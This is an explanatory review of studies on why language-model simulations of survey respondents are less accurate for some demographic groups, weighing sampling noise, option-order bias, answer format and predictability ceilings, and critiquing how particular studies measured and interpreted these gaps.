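Another possible explanation is that about 80% of these respondents are white. Each person has their own 50 numbers, but everyone shares the rest of the system, including the numbers that represent each question. Training reduces the total error, so it fits the shared parts mainly to white respondents. Black respondents' answers to different questions might be just as strongly related, but in a different pattern. A system trained mostly on white people would then predict their answers less accurately, while a system trained on Black people might predict them just as well.

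The method that uses question numbers instead of text doesn't rule this out, because the numbers are also the same for everyone. Kim and Lee acknowledge that having fewer training cases for marginalised groups may contribute to the gaps.

Group sizes give a rough test of whether a shortage of training data explains the gaps. People with graduate degrees have the highest score in the table, though they make up only 8% of the sample. People who stopped at high school make up half of the sample and score lower. The highest-income fifth also scores higher than the lowest, and strong Republicans score higher than Independents, though in both cases the higher-scoring group is smaller. A shortage of training data is therefore a poor explanation for the gaps by education, income and party. It could explain some or all of the gap by race, because there the scores fall in the same order as the group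 sizes.

This test isn't conclusive, because a system can learn to predict a small group from other people's data if the group's opinions follow the same patterns, as graduates' might. A better test would be to train the system on equal numbers of Black and white respondents, or train a separate system for each group, and see whether the gap closed.

A system can also rank many answers correctly just by knowing which opinions are popular. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers, so that the system predicted each person's answers using someone else's numbers, AUC on the harder task fell from 0.857 to 0.720, still far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This makes it easier to score well on people who hold popular opinions. Kim and Lee suggest that white and richer respondents may be closer to a widely shared outlook. If so, a lower score for Black respondents could partly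 mean that they disagree with the majority more often, not that their beliefs are less organised.

### Noise in the benchmark

Because of sampling error in the benchmark survey, subgroup error makes even a perfect model look worse for small groups. For a simple random sample of n people from a group in which a share p holds an opinion, the average size of the sampling error is roughly:

average sampling error ≈ 0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

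This is the average miss, so it is smaller than the usual 95% margin of error. At 50% support, it works out as follows:

| People surveyed in the group | Average sampling error, in points |
|---|---|
| 150 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 |

A perfect model would therefore appear to be 2 points less accurate for a group of 150 than for a group of 1,000. Sampling errors are smaller when opinion is lopsided. If support is 10% or 90%, the error for a group of 150 is about 2 points. Errors are usually larger in real surveys, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others.

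Absolute errors can't be negative, so random misses in both directions add to their average instead of cancelling out. Individual accuracy doesn't have this bias. A small group makes the score less certain, but chance is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

Researchers can measure sampling noise by scoring real people's answers as if they were a model's predictions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* does this by comparing two equally large samples of respondents from the same survey, and calls the result the human floor. Both samples contain sampling error, so the floor for two groups of 150 would be about 4.6 points at 50% support. A model with an error of 5 points for a group of that size would be about as accurate as a second survey of the same size.

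Most reported subgroup errors, including Verasight's for racial groups, are well above this. Subtracting 3.3 points from them would overcorrect, because the survey's error sometimes offsets the model's. If the two are independent, they combine roughly like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

observed error ≈ √(model's error² + sampling error²)

If a model's real error were 8 points for both groups, the observed error would be about 8.6 points for the group of 150 and 8.1 for the group of 1,000. That gap is about half a point, compared with 2 points for a perfect model. Sampling error could therefore explain much of the gap between groups for a very accurate model, but only a little of it for the models tested so far.

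### What unpredictability doesn't explain

Unpredictable individuals can't by themselves explain a large subgroup error in a big group, because their individual differences average out. They also can't explain why some models in *Necessary for What?* put Catholics and atheists in the wrong order.

The results also differ on which groups are harder to predict. Smith found that Pew's digital twins were less accurate for Republicans, and every model that Shor and colleagues tested had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats. But in Kim and Lee's main test, strong Republicans were slightly easier to predict than strong Democrats. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* found lower accuracy for women and older people, but in Kim and Lee's test women were slightly easier to predict than men (0.871 against 0.865), and people aged 60 to 74 were easier than those under 30 (0.873 against 0.859).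 Personas contain much less information than Kim and Lee's system had, so the order of the groups could be different for personas, but nothing in these results suggests that Republicans, women or older people are inherently hard to predict.

Finally, unpredictability limits accuracy equally for any two models that receive the same information about the same people. It therefore can't explain why Llama 3 and GPT-5 erred in opposite directions about conservatives in the climate study.

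## The case that the gaps come from how the question is put to the model

A model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. If reversing the order of the options changes its predictions, the cause can't be what the model has learned about a group or how predictable the group is, because neither has changed. Some accuracy gaps may come from how the question is put, including the order of the options, the wording of the persona and the required form of the reply.

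### How a preference for a letter can become an accuracy gap

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs this survey, which asks about topics such as health insurance, work and income. Each prompt listed the options as A, B and so on, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. They used no personas, so the test covered only the models' default answers.

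Their argument starts with a preference for certain letters. They shuffled the options and calculated:

A-bias = share of answers that are "A" − 1 ÷ number of options

A-bias, the tendency to choose the option labeled "A" regardless of what it says, would be zero for a model that responded only to the content of the options. All the models had substantial A-bias, and the smaller ones had the most. In the researchers' illustration, a model asked whether someone has given birth in the past year assigns a probability of about 0.8 to "A", both when A means yes and when it means no.

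Averaging a model's answers over every order of the options cancels this preference, but the result is often close to an even split. In the illustration, the averaged answer would mean that about half of all people had a baby last year. Base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, gave nearly even splits on every question. The assistants' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census figures. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

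A model that splits its answers evenly will appear to best represent the group whose answers are also most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models with the populations of the 50 US states, and again in opinion surveys, including Pew's American Trends Panel. This weakens some of the early evidence of bias. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models poorly matched the opinions of widowed people and people over 65. But of the marital-status and age groups in those surveys, these two gave answers furthest from an even split, so a model with no information about any group could have produced the same result.

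### An example with four options

Suppose that two groups answer a question like this:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| United group | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

A model with no information about either group picks option A 55% of the time and each of the other three options 15% of the time. The next table shows its subgroup error in percentage points. The last row is for a different model, which always answers "strongly agree", the most common answer in both groups.

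| Model's answers | Error for divided group | Error for united group |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, and A is "strongly agree" | 12.5 | 5 |
| Prefers A, and A is "strongly disagree" | 17.5 | 25 |
| Prefers A, averaged over all orders | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 35 | 20 |

When "strongly agree" is listed first, the model looks more accurate about the united group, but only because that group's most common answer is then option A. Reversing the order of the options reverses the gap. Averaging over all orders gives each option 25%, which removes the effect of the letters but leaves a 15-point gap in favour of the divided group, because that group's answers were already almost evenly split. A group that is united on taxes may be divided on schools, so the group that looks badly represented can change from question to question.

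Personas often have the opposite effect and bunch a model's answers together, as in the last row, where the model is least accurate about the divided group. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports this pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The closer people's answers to a question were to an even split, the more groups the model failed to imitate. Two studies could therefore disagree about which group a model represents badly because one used a format that spreads answers out and the other used one that bunches them together.

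### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of evenly split groups on models from 2025 or 2026. Partial retests suggest that some newer models are still biased towards certain positions, but that the best ones no longer tend towards an even split.

*Survey Response Generation* tested ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with the options in original and reversed order, and with and without letter labels. It used Fleiss's kappa to measure how well the answers agreed across these versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The largest models scored 0.27 when researchers read answers from the probabilities of the first word, which is close to the method Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, and 0.74 when software forced the models to pick a listed option. Much of the instability therefore comes from the first-word method, which researchers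 can avoid.

How much the order of the options affects commercial models' answers seems to depend on the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does not study public opinion, but it shuffled the options for Claude, Gemini and GPT models. On questions with five options, all three chose each position at a rate within about 2 points of the expected 20%. On two-option questions about arms control, GPT picked the second option 62% of the time and Gemini 50%.

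*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that models' predictions drift towards an even split between answers. It used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. When Claude Opus 4.6 stated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, its average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.142. An even split would have been further off, at 0.271.

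Grief-Albert and colleagues also had smaller models reply in their own words as members of six groups, including Democrats and Protestants. Another model then matched each reply to one of the survey's options. The prompts listed no options, so option order couldn't affect the replies. The three assistants still made the groups about twice as different from each other as they really were, while the base models they were built from shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The most likely cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant, although the prompts for the two types of model were not identical.

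### Asking for percentages instead of simulating people

In March 2026, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* compared two ways of getting a group's opinions from GPT-4o-mini. In one, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group, explaining its choice each time. In the other, it stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The benchmark was 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which had about 60,000 respondents. The researchers divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race.

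Asking the model to state percentages was more accurate than having it simulate people for 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The error score, which is 0 for a perfect match, averaged 0.09 for stated percentages and roughly 0.20 for simulated people. The simulated members of a group often gave the same answer all 20 times, so simulation did better only when nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

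The next table shows how the error for stated percentages varied between groups, after the researchers used regression to allow for differences between questions.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white people | White people | −0.001 |
| Women | Men | +0.001 |
| Very liberal people | Moderates | −0.002 |
| Liberals | Moderates | +0.003 |
| Conservatives | Moderates | +0.015 |
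| Very conservative people | Moderates | +0.016 |

The differences by race and gender are indistinguishable from zero. The extra error for conservatives is real but modest, at about a sixth of the average error.

The absence of a racial gap suggests that simulating individuals could create the gap, but the evidence is weak. The study reports results by group only for percentages the model stated directly, so it doesn't show that simulation would have produced a racial gap on the same questions. It also puts everyone who isn't white into one group, where opposite errors can cancel out. In Verasight's June 2025 poll, the same model erred in opposite directions for Black respondents and those in the "other race" category. Every prompt also stated the group's ideology, so race may have added little to the predictions.

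### Lists and probabilities

A stricter test keeps the same simulated people and changes only the form of their answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) reports such a test for questions that let people tick several options. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but this conflict of interest is less worrying because the results mostly count against the evidence that sellers of such panels usually offer.

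Each panel had up to 500 personas with four attributes, such as age and region. Answering as each persona, the model either listed the options that applied or gave the chance, from 0 to 100, that the persona would tick each option. The main results cover two sets of American questions and one German question, with three to five models on each.

When the models answered with lists, 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option had no persona who ticked the option. About 22% of the real American respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no persona who had. When the models answered with probabilities, every option received some support. This is easy to achieve, because an option disappears only if every persona gives it a chance of exactly zero.

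Switching to probabilities reduced the average error on the American questions by 4.5 to 7.3 points in all eight comparisons. The German question allowed each person only two choices, and there the switch made two of three models much less accurate because the probabilities added up to far more than two. Scaling them down to fit that limit removed the problem.

The form of the answer also changed how much the groups appeared to differ. Doudkin compared 30 demographic groups on 13 life events, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models answered with lists, they gave all 30 groups the same figure for eight or nine of the 13 events. They ranked the groups fairly well on most events when they answered with probabilities, but set the overall levels too high or too low.

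| Method | Average error for the 30 groups, in points |
|---|---|
| Lists | 11.4 and 12.1 |
| Probabilities | 6.1 and 5.1 |
| Giving every group the national figures | 4.9 |

A researcher who used lists would conclude that the models erase differences between groups, while one who used probabilities would conclude that the models capture the differences but misjudge the levels. Neither format was more accurate than using the national figures. The study doesn't compare accuracy by race, so it shows that the format can hide differences between groups, but not that it causes any particular accuracy gap.

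### Wording, layout and model updates

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo imitate 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and rate various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Leaving politics out of the personas greatly increased the error in ratings of parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims and gay people, but made little difference to ratings of racial groups. Writing the personas with "I am" instead of "You are" reduced the exaggerated hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but made the ratings less accurate overall.

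Bisbee and colleagues also ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. Ratings that were 40 points apart in April were about 37 points apart on average in June, a change that could be due to chance. In July, after OpenAI had updated the model in late June, the same ratings were about 30 points apart. A study that found exaggerated differences between groups in the spring might have found smaller ones in the summer with the same prompt.

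Later studies found that other changes to the prompt, besides reordering a persona's attributes, also affect the answers. *QSTN* (2025) found that showing related questions together instead of one at a time improved the match with group opinions by about 8% in its reference model, though some smaller models did best with other layouts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked the same questions in Lithuanian and English, and the average answer to a question differed by 0.26 points on the answer scale, about five times the variation between repeated runs.

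The format of a question can create a gap in accuracy between groups even if it shifts the model's answers equally for every group. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale changed a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale, in the same direction for every group. If the model placed one group too low and another too high, an upward shift would make it more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second.

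### Which gaps survive a change of format

Finding the same gap with many models and formats helps rule out an artefact only if the formats are different enough. Personas and digital twins usually both produce one answer per simulated person, which tends to make groups look unanimous, so agreement between them adds little evidence that the gap is real. A more informative test is to change the format completely and see whether the gap remains.

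Some errors remain when the question format changes. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas running on GPT-6-sol were off by an average of 31 points on seven questions with the options in their original order, 33 with the options shuffled, and 29 when they had to choose between two positions. On housing, 99% of personas put the same policy among their top two choices, compared with 34% of real people. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), randomising the order of the questions reduced Gemini's error from 16.8 to 14.8 points but didn't reverse any of its biases. These are errors for whole samples, so they don't show what causes the gaps between groups, but they make it unlikely that order explains most of the error in current models.

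*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small older model. Predictions based on that activity were 21% to 31% closer to Pew's survey results than the model's own answers were, so some of the error arises when the model turns information into an answer. But rewording the question can't recover information that the model doesn't have, and the internal activity was a poor guide to how groups defined by race and religion differ. Its correlation with the real differences was between 0.2 and 0.3 for those groups, compared with about 0.6 for groups defined by education and income.

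Kim and Lee's system changes the format the most, because it uses neither personas nor lettered options. The table compares its results with those from the other two formats.

| Group | Personas or digital twins | Stated percentages | Kim and Lee's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with less education or lower incomes | Less accurate (Ratto) | No result | Less accurate |
| Racial and ethnic minorities | Less accurate (Ratto; Smith for Black adults) | No gap between white and non-white people | Less accurate |
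| Conservatives or Republicans | Less accurate for Republicans (Smith) | Less accurate for conservatives | Strong Republicans slightly easier to predict than strong Democrats |
| Women | Less accurate in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* | No gap | Slightly easier to predict than men |
| Older people | Conflicting | No result | Slightly easier to predict than the young |

The gaps by education and income are the most likely to be more than artefacts of how the question is put, although nobody seems to have checked them by asking the model to state percentages. The racial gap appears to be real when measured by how accurately the model predicts individuals' answers. It remains uncertain for subgroup error until someone tests stated percentages for Black, Hispanic and Asian people separately.

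The gap for conservatives is the only one known to persist when models state percentages instead of simulating people. The evidence for the related gap for Republicans is weaker, because Verasight's 2026 test, which asked for probabilities, found larger errors for Democrats. The gaps by gender and age disappear or reverse too easily to count as general features of language models.

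## Whether the gaps remain after allowing for predictability

An accuracy gap that survives a change of format could still come from real differences in how predictable people are. To find out how much of it does, researchers need to compare each group's accuracy with its predictability ceiling. Suppose a model performs like this:

| | First group | Second group | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
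| Accuracy | 88% | 60% | 28 |
| Predictability ceiling | 92% | 75% | 17 |
| Points below the ceiling | 4 | 15 | 11 |

The difference in ceilings accounts for 17 of the 28 points, because even the best possible predictor would do that much worse for the second group. The other 11 points come from errors that a better model or prompt could avoid.

Those 11 points understate how much worse the model is at predicting the second group. Suppose opinion splits 75–25 within every profile in that group. If the model predicts the less common answer for a profile, its accuracy for people with that profile falls from 75% to 25%. To be 15 points below the ceiling, it must do this for 30% of the group. In the first group, where opinion splits 92–8, it does this for only about 5%.

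### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general version of this calculation. They split a group's average error as follows:

error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would make with the same information. A ceiling of 75% means noise of 25%.
- Bias is the error from the model's typical prediction differing from the best possible one.
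- Variance is the error from predictions that change when researchers train the model on a different sample of people.

The accuracy gap is the sum of the two groups' differences in noise, bias and variance. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the exact formula gives some terms a smaller or negative weight, because a model that doesn't make the best prediction is sometimes right by luck.

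Bias in this sense is broader than model bias. A model that always picks the first option has a large bias even if it has learned nothing false about the group. The split can therefore separate predictability from the other two explanations, but not a flaw in the model from an effect of the test.

The concept of variance also needs some adapting, because a language model that has not trained on the survey has no sample of respondents to vary. But its answers still change with the prompt. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing the order of the options changed 10% to 11% of two Claude models' predictions for the General Social Survey, while running the same prompt twice changed only 1% to 3%. The study doesn't break these figures down by group, so they don't show whether variance widens any accuracy gap.

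Noise is the hardest part to measure. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, researchers usually don't know what the best possible predictor is, so they often can't estimate noise or bias directly. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to estimate noise on census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For men, one method gave a range of 10% to 19%, and another gave 0.1% to 4%. Every method gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so the direction of the difference was more certain than its size.

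Comparing two models avoids this problem. If both have the same information about the same people, noise is the same for both, so any difference between their accuracy gaps must come from bias or variance.

### An adjusted comparison of the United States and Chile

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, by Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, is the most direct attempt to adjust accuracy gaps for predictability. The researchers used personas to predict votes in the 2020 US presidential election, the 2021 Chilean presidential runoff and Chile's 2022 referendum on a new constitution. They also used them to predict opinions on abortion in both countries. The US answers came from the American National Election Studies and the Chilean ones from a late 2022 survey by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a research centre in Santiago.

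They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-13B and Mistral, all now old models, and a version of Llama they had trained on other Chilean surveys. The personas included gender, age, region, education, social class, religion, party, ideology and interest in politics. The researchers wrote the prompt in English, gave five examples and instructed the model to reason before answering.

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers fitted a random forest to the same data. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by their attributes. The researchers then divided each language model's accuracy by the forest's. The table shows the results for Llama-13B, which they judged the best model overall.

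| Prediction | Forest | Llama-13B | Llama-13B ÷ forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential vote | 92% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Chilean presidential vote | 90% | 69% | 0.77 |
| Abortion, US | 70% | 61% | 0.87 |
| Abortion, Chile | 97% | 52% | 0.54 |
| Chilean referendum | 92% | 65% | 0.71 |

Dividing a model's score by the ceiling can give a different answer from subtracting the score from the ceiling. If a model scores 90% against a ceiling of 100% in one group and 54% against a ceiling of 60% in another, both ratios are 0.90, but the model is 10 points below the ceiling in the first group and 6 points below it in the second.

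After allowing for predictability, Llama-13B still predicted centrists less accurately than people on the left or right in both countries. In Chile, it also did worse for women, older people, less educated people and those from lower social classes. In the United States, accuracy fell less with age and lower education, and differed little by gender or class.

The researchers concluded that the language model is biased against Chilean women, because its accuracy differed by gender while the random forest's did not. They attributed the gap between the countries to training text that is mostly about the United States.

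### Where the study's text and tables disagree

The study also uses regressions to estimate how each attribute affects the chance of a correct prediction when the others stay the same. They use the raw predictions, without dividing by the forest's accuracy, so they don't show which gaps remain after that adjustment. The next table gives the main coefficients. A negative number means lower accuracy than for the comparison group, and p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

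| Group | Compared with | Chile | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.24 (p = 0.02) | 0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Low education | High education | −0.51 (p = 0.001) | −0.13 (p = 0.87) |
| Low income | High income | −0.01 (p = 0.97) | −0.50 (p = 0.03) |
| Non-white people | White people | Not tested | 0.12 (p = 0.51) |
| Left | No stated ideology | 1.09 (p < 0.001) | 1.08 (p < 0.001) |
| Centre | No stated ideology | 0.11 (p = 0.43) | −0.49 (p = 0.05) |
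| Right | No stated ideology | 1.15 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.34) |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For example, −0.51 means that the odds of a correct prediction were about 40% lower for less educated Chileans than for highly educated ones.

The abstract lists race among the attributes that significantly affect accuracy in the United States, but the coefficient for non-white people is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Race comes close to significance only in a version that combines it with gender, where non-white women get an extra −0.59 (p = 0.08). But that version also has positive coefficients for being non-white (0.44) and being a woman (0.15), so non-white women end up almost exactly level with white men. The table therefore doesn't support the "pronounced racial bias" that the discussion describes.

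The discussion also wrongly lists left-leaning American women among the people whose opinions the model predicts less accurately. The coefficient for combining the two attributes is strongly positive (1.58, p = 0.003), and the odds of a correct prediction were more than twice as high for left-leaning women as for left-leaning men. The study's results section describes this correctly.

The findings on income and social class depend on the method. The adjusted scores show a gap by social class in Chile but not in the United States, while the regressions show a gap by income in the United States but not in Chile. In Chile, this could be because poorer people are often less educated, and the regression attributes their lower accuracy to education. That explanation fits the US result less well, because the regression showed no clear effect of education there.

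Some of the US results are also too imprecise to rule out a gap. Cleaning the data reduced the US sample from more than 8,000 responses to 660. The coefficient for low education has an implied standard error of about 0.8, so a gap as large as the Chilean one would fit the data easily. These figures come from the January 2025 preprint, and a retitled version appeared in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026.

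### Why the forest's ceiling may be too high

A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the forest on the same people they fitted it to. A forest can partly memorise those people's answers, which makes the answers look more predictable than they are.

Suppose everyone answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. No predictor could be right about more than half of new respondents, on average. But a predictor that has already seen the answers can pick the most common one for each profile and appear to do much better:

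| People who share each profile | Apparent accuracy | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

Memorising tends to raise the apparent ceiling most for small groups, because they usually have fewer people with each profile. It also raises the ceiling more for groups whose answers are hard to predict, because a forest gains little by memorising answers it would have predicted correctly anyway. An inflated ceiling overstates the remaining gap for those groups by making the model's accuracy look further below what is possible.

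In the example at the start of this section, suppose the second group's true ceiling was 65% and memorising raised the estimate to 75%. The model would then be 5 points below the true ceiling for that group, compared with 4 points for the first group. Differences in predictability would account for 27 points of the 28-point gap, but the inflated ceiling would make 11 points look avoidable.

The forest's results for abortion suggest that it memorised many of the Chilean answers. A persona's few attributes are unlikely to determine 97% of Chileans' opinions on abortion when similar attributes determine only 70% of Americans'. If the true ceiling were 70% in Chile too, Llama-13B's adjusted score there would be 0.74 instead of 0.54. The forest was about 93% accurate on average across the three Chilean questions, so its accuracy can't differ much between groups, and dividing by it hardly changes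 the raw gaps.

This also weakens the comparison between countries. Llama-13B predicted American presidential votes better than Chilean ones by 19 points, but the gap fell to 7 points when the researchers removed political attributes from the personas. Party and ideology may reveal more about how Americans vote than about how Chileans do. A good ceiling on accuracy would account for that difference, but one set by a random forest that had memorised the Chilean answers would not.

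Memorising probably affects the result for centrists the most, because they were the hardest ideological group for the forest to predict. Llama-13B correctly predicted only 50% of the answers from centrist men in Chile. If their true ceiling were 60%, its adjusted score should be 0.83, but if the forest's estimate of the ceiling were 90%, the score would be 0.56. Small group size matters less for the result for Chilean women, since women are about half the population, but that result still depends on whether their answers were truly as predictable as men's.

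The forest also isn't an upper limit on how closely predicted answer shares can match the survey's. On abortion in the United States, Llama-13B's predicted shares were 1.22 times as similar to the survey's as the forest's were. A forest is trained to predict individual answers accurately, which can make its overall split less accurate.

### Comparing models with people's own answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of memorisation by interviewing people twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses a survey in which most respondents answered the same questions again ten days later. Park and colleagues used a two-week interval in 2024. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues' models, when given long interviews, predicted people's answers almost as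 accurately as people repeated them.

The ceiling on accuracy is usually higher than the share of answers that people repeat. Re-interviews also measure how predictable people would be to someone who knew them very well, rather than how predictable they are from a short persona.

That makes re-interviews useful for finding out where noise comes from. Suppose they implied that a predictor with perfect knowledge of each person could reach 95% in both groups in the opening example. The ceilings of 92% and 75% would then differ only because the personas left out more relevant information about the second group, and better questions could, in principle, close the whole 17-point gap. If even perfect knowledge allowed only 75% accuracy in the second group, no extra information would raise that group's ceiling.

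Researchers can estimate the ceiling on accuracy in predicting differences between groups by comparing two random halves of the same survey. Bafna and colleagues did this in Baltimore. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic details of 1,271 residents and their answers to 258 questions from 2025, then had it predict answers to 22 questions from the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions before anyone answered the 2026 survey, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

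The researchers ranked the questions by how far two groups' average answers differed and in which direction. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The second column of the next table compares the rankings from the two halves of the 2026 respondents, and the third compares the model's ranking with the ranking from half of the respondents.

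| Groups compared | Agreement between two halves of the survey | Agreement between model and half of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black and white residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The model did almost as well as real people for place and employment. Its modest score for employment is therefore mostly due to the survey, which included only 51 unemployed people. Sampling noise can't explain the model's lower score for race, because the two halves of the survey agreed well about differences between Black and white residents.

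The result for ideology is harder to interpret. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that the results from the two halves of the survey barely matched. The model still did worse than this ceiling, but the ceiling is so low and uncertain that the comparison provides little evidence of how well the model can predict conservatives' opinions.

Predictions can also match the survey's ranking but get the size of differences wrong. In the published predictions, the average difference between workers and unemployed people was 0.72 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.32 in the survey. Part of the excess arises because the synthetic answers varied less than real ones, which makes any difference look larger in standard deviations. The average difference between Black and white residents was 0.41 in the predictions and 0.31 in the survey.

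### Comparing models with statistical predictors

The other way to avoid memorising is to fit a statistical predictor to some respondents and test it on different ones. Apart from chance variation in who was tested, the predictor's accuracy is achievable with the available information. The highest achievable accuracy may be greater, so this method can show that a language model's errors are avoidable but can't prove that they are unavoidable.

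Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, tested a random forest this way on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They fitted it to two thirds of the respondents and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted everyone. Two fairly small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, predicted individuals about as well as the forest without seeing any respondents' answers to those questions. They also came closer than the forest to the share of respondents who gave each answer. So a forest that has to predict new people does not necessarily do better than a language model, at least for Americans. The study compares accuracy across questions and types of background information, but not across demographic groups.

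*When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026, makes a similar comparison with several statistical predictors, using 10 questions from the General Social Survey between 2016 and 2024 and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The researchers fitted the statistical predictors on half of the respondents and drew everyone they tested from the other half. The table shows individual accuracy on the General Social Survey.

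| Predictor | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.2% |
| Most common answer among similar people | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating probabilities | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, giving one answer | 58.7% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stating probabilities | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, giving one answer | 49.6% |

The second row uses people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 of the respondents used for fitting match, it matches on education and race alone, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone.

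Logistic regression was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best language model, so the model could probably have avoided errors on at least that share of the answers. But regression also got about 38% of the answers wrong. If that is close to the best accuracy possible from demographics, most of the language model's errors came from how little demographics reveal about individuals.

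On the World Values Survey, the language models fell much further behind the lookup of similar people, so more of their error was avoidable. Many of these questions use scales from 1 to 10, on which exact matches are rare, but the models' answers were also further from the real ones on average. The lookup had the advantage of using answers from other people in each country, while the models had to rely on their training.

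The benchmark also shows an error that noise can't explain. Americans' political views account for about 10% of the variation in their answers on whether men should go out to work while women look after the home, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure is about 1.5% for Americans and, in one case, about 67% for the models. Giving everyone their most likely answer can exaggerate differences between groups, but political views explain so little of people's confidence in banks that the most likely answer would usually be the same for liberals and conservatives.

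These results don't show whether accuracy gaps remain after allowing for predictability, because the study combines all demographic groups in its accuracy scores. A model could match the lookup overall by doing better for white respondents and worse for Black respondents. Ratto's finding that models did worse than the survey average has the same limitation unless the comparison is separate for each group. Kim and Lee found similar gaps with and without a language model, which suggests that predictability matters, but they didn't use personas.

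*Necessary for What?* comes closer to separating the explanations because it compares language models with a held-out regression attribute by attribute, but it doesn't report how accurately either predicts each group's opinions.

A direct test would report the accuracy of both a language model and a held-out regression for every group. Suppose the regression scored 86% for the first group in the opening example and 69% for the second. Its gap would be 17 points, while the language model's is 28. The extra 11 points could not come from noise, because both predictors had the same information about the same people. It would also be possible to predict the second group's answers with at least 69% accuracy, which is 9 points higher than the language model's score.

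The data and code for *When Synthetic Users Fail* are public, so this test would be fairly easy to run. However, it would detect only large differences without a larger sample. The language models predicted 993 answers from the General Social Survey, and if a third of those came from Black respondents, the margin of error on the models' accuracy for that group would be about 5 points.

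## Whether more data about people narrows the gaps

If an accuracy gap shrinks when a model gets better information, the part that disappeared was not caused by irreducible noise. If the gap stays the same, it could come from noise or from a bias that the new information doesn't correct.

The effect also depends on whether the data describes groups or individuals. Training a model on survey results teaches it how groups tend to answer, but it doesn't change the facts in the prompt or the predictability ceiling, so any improvement must come from reduced model bias or an artifact of the test. Adding an interview to the prompt leaves the model unchanged but supplies more facts about one person, which can raise the ceiling. If predictions then improve, the short persona may have left out something useful, or the extra detail may have overridden a stereotype.

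### Training on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Each training example paired a question and a group, such as people in the South, with the share of that group who chose each answer. Training moved the models' probabilities for the answer letters closer to those shares. Each of the 22 groups had the same number of examples, so white respondents didn't dominate as they do in an ordinary sample.

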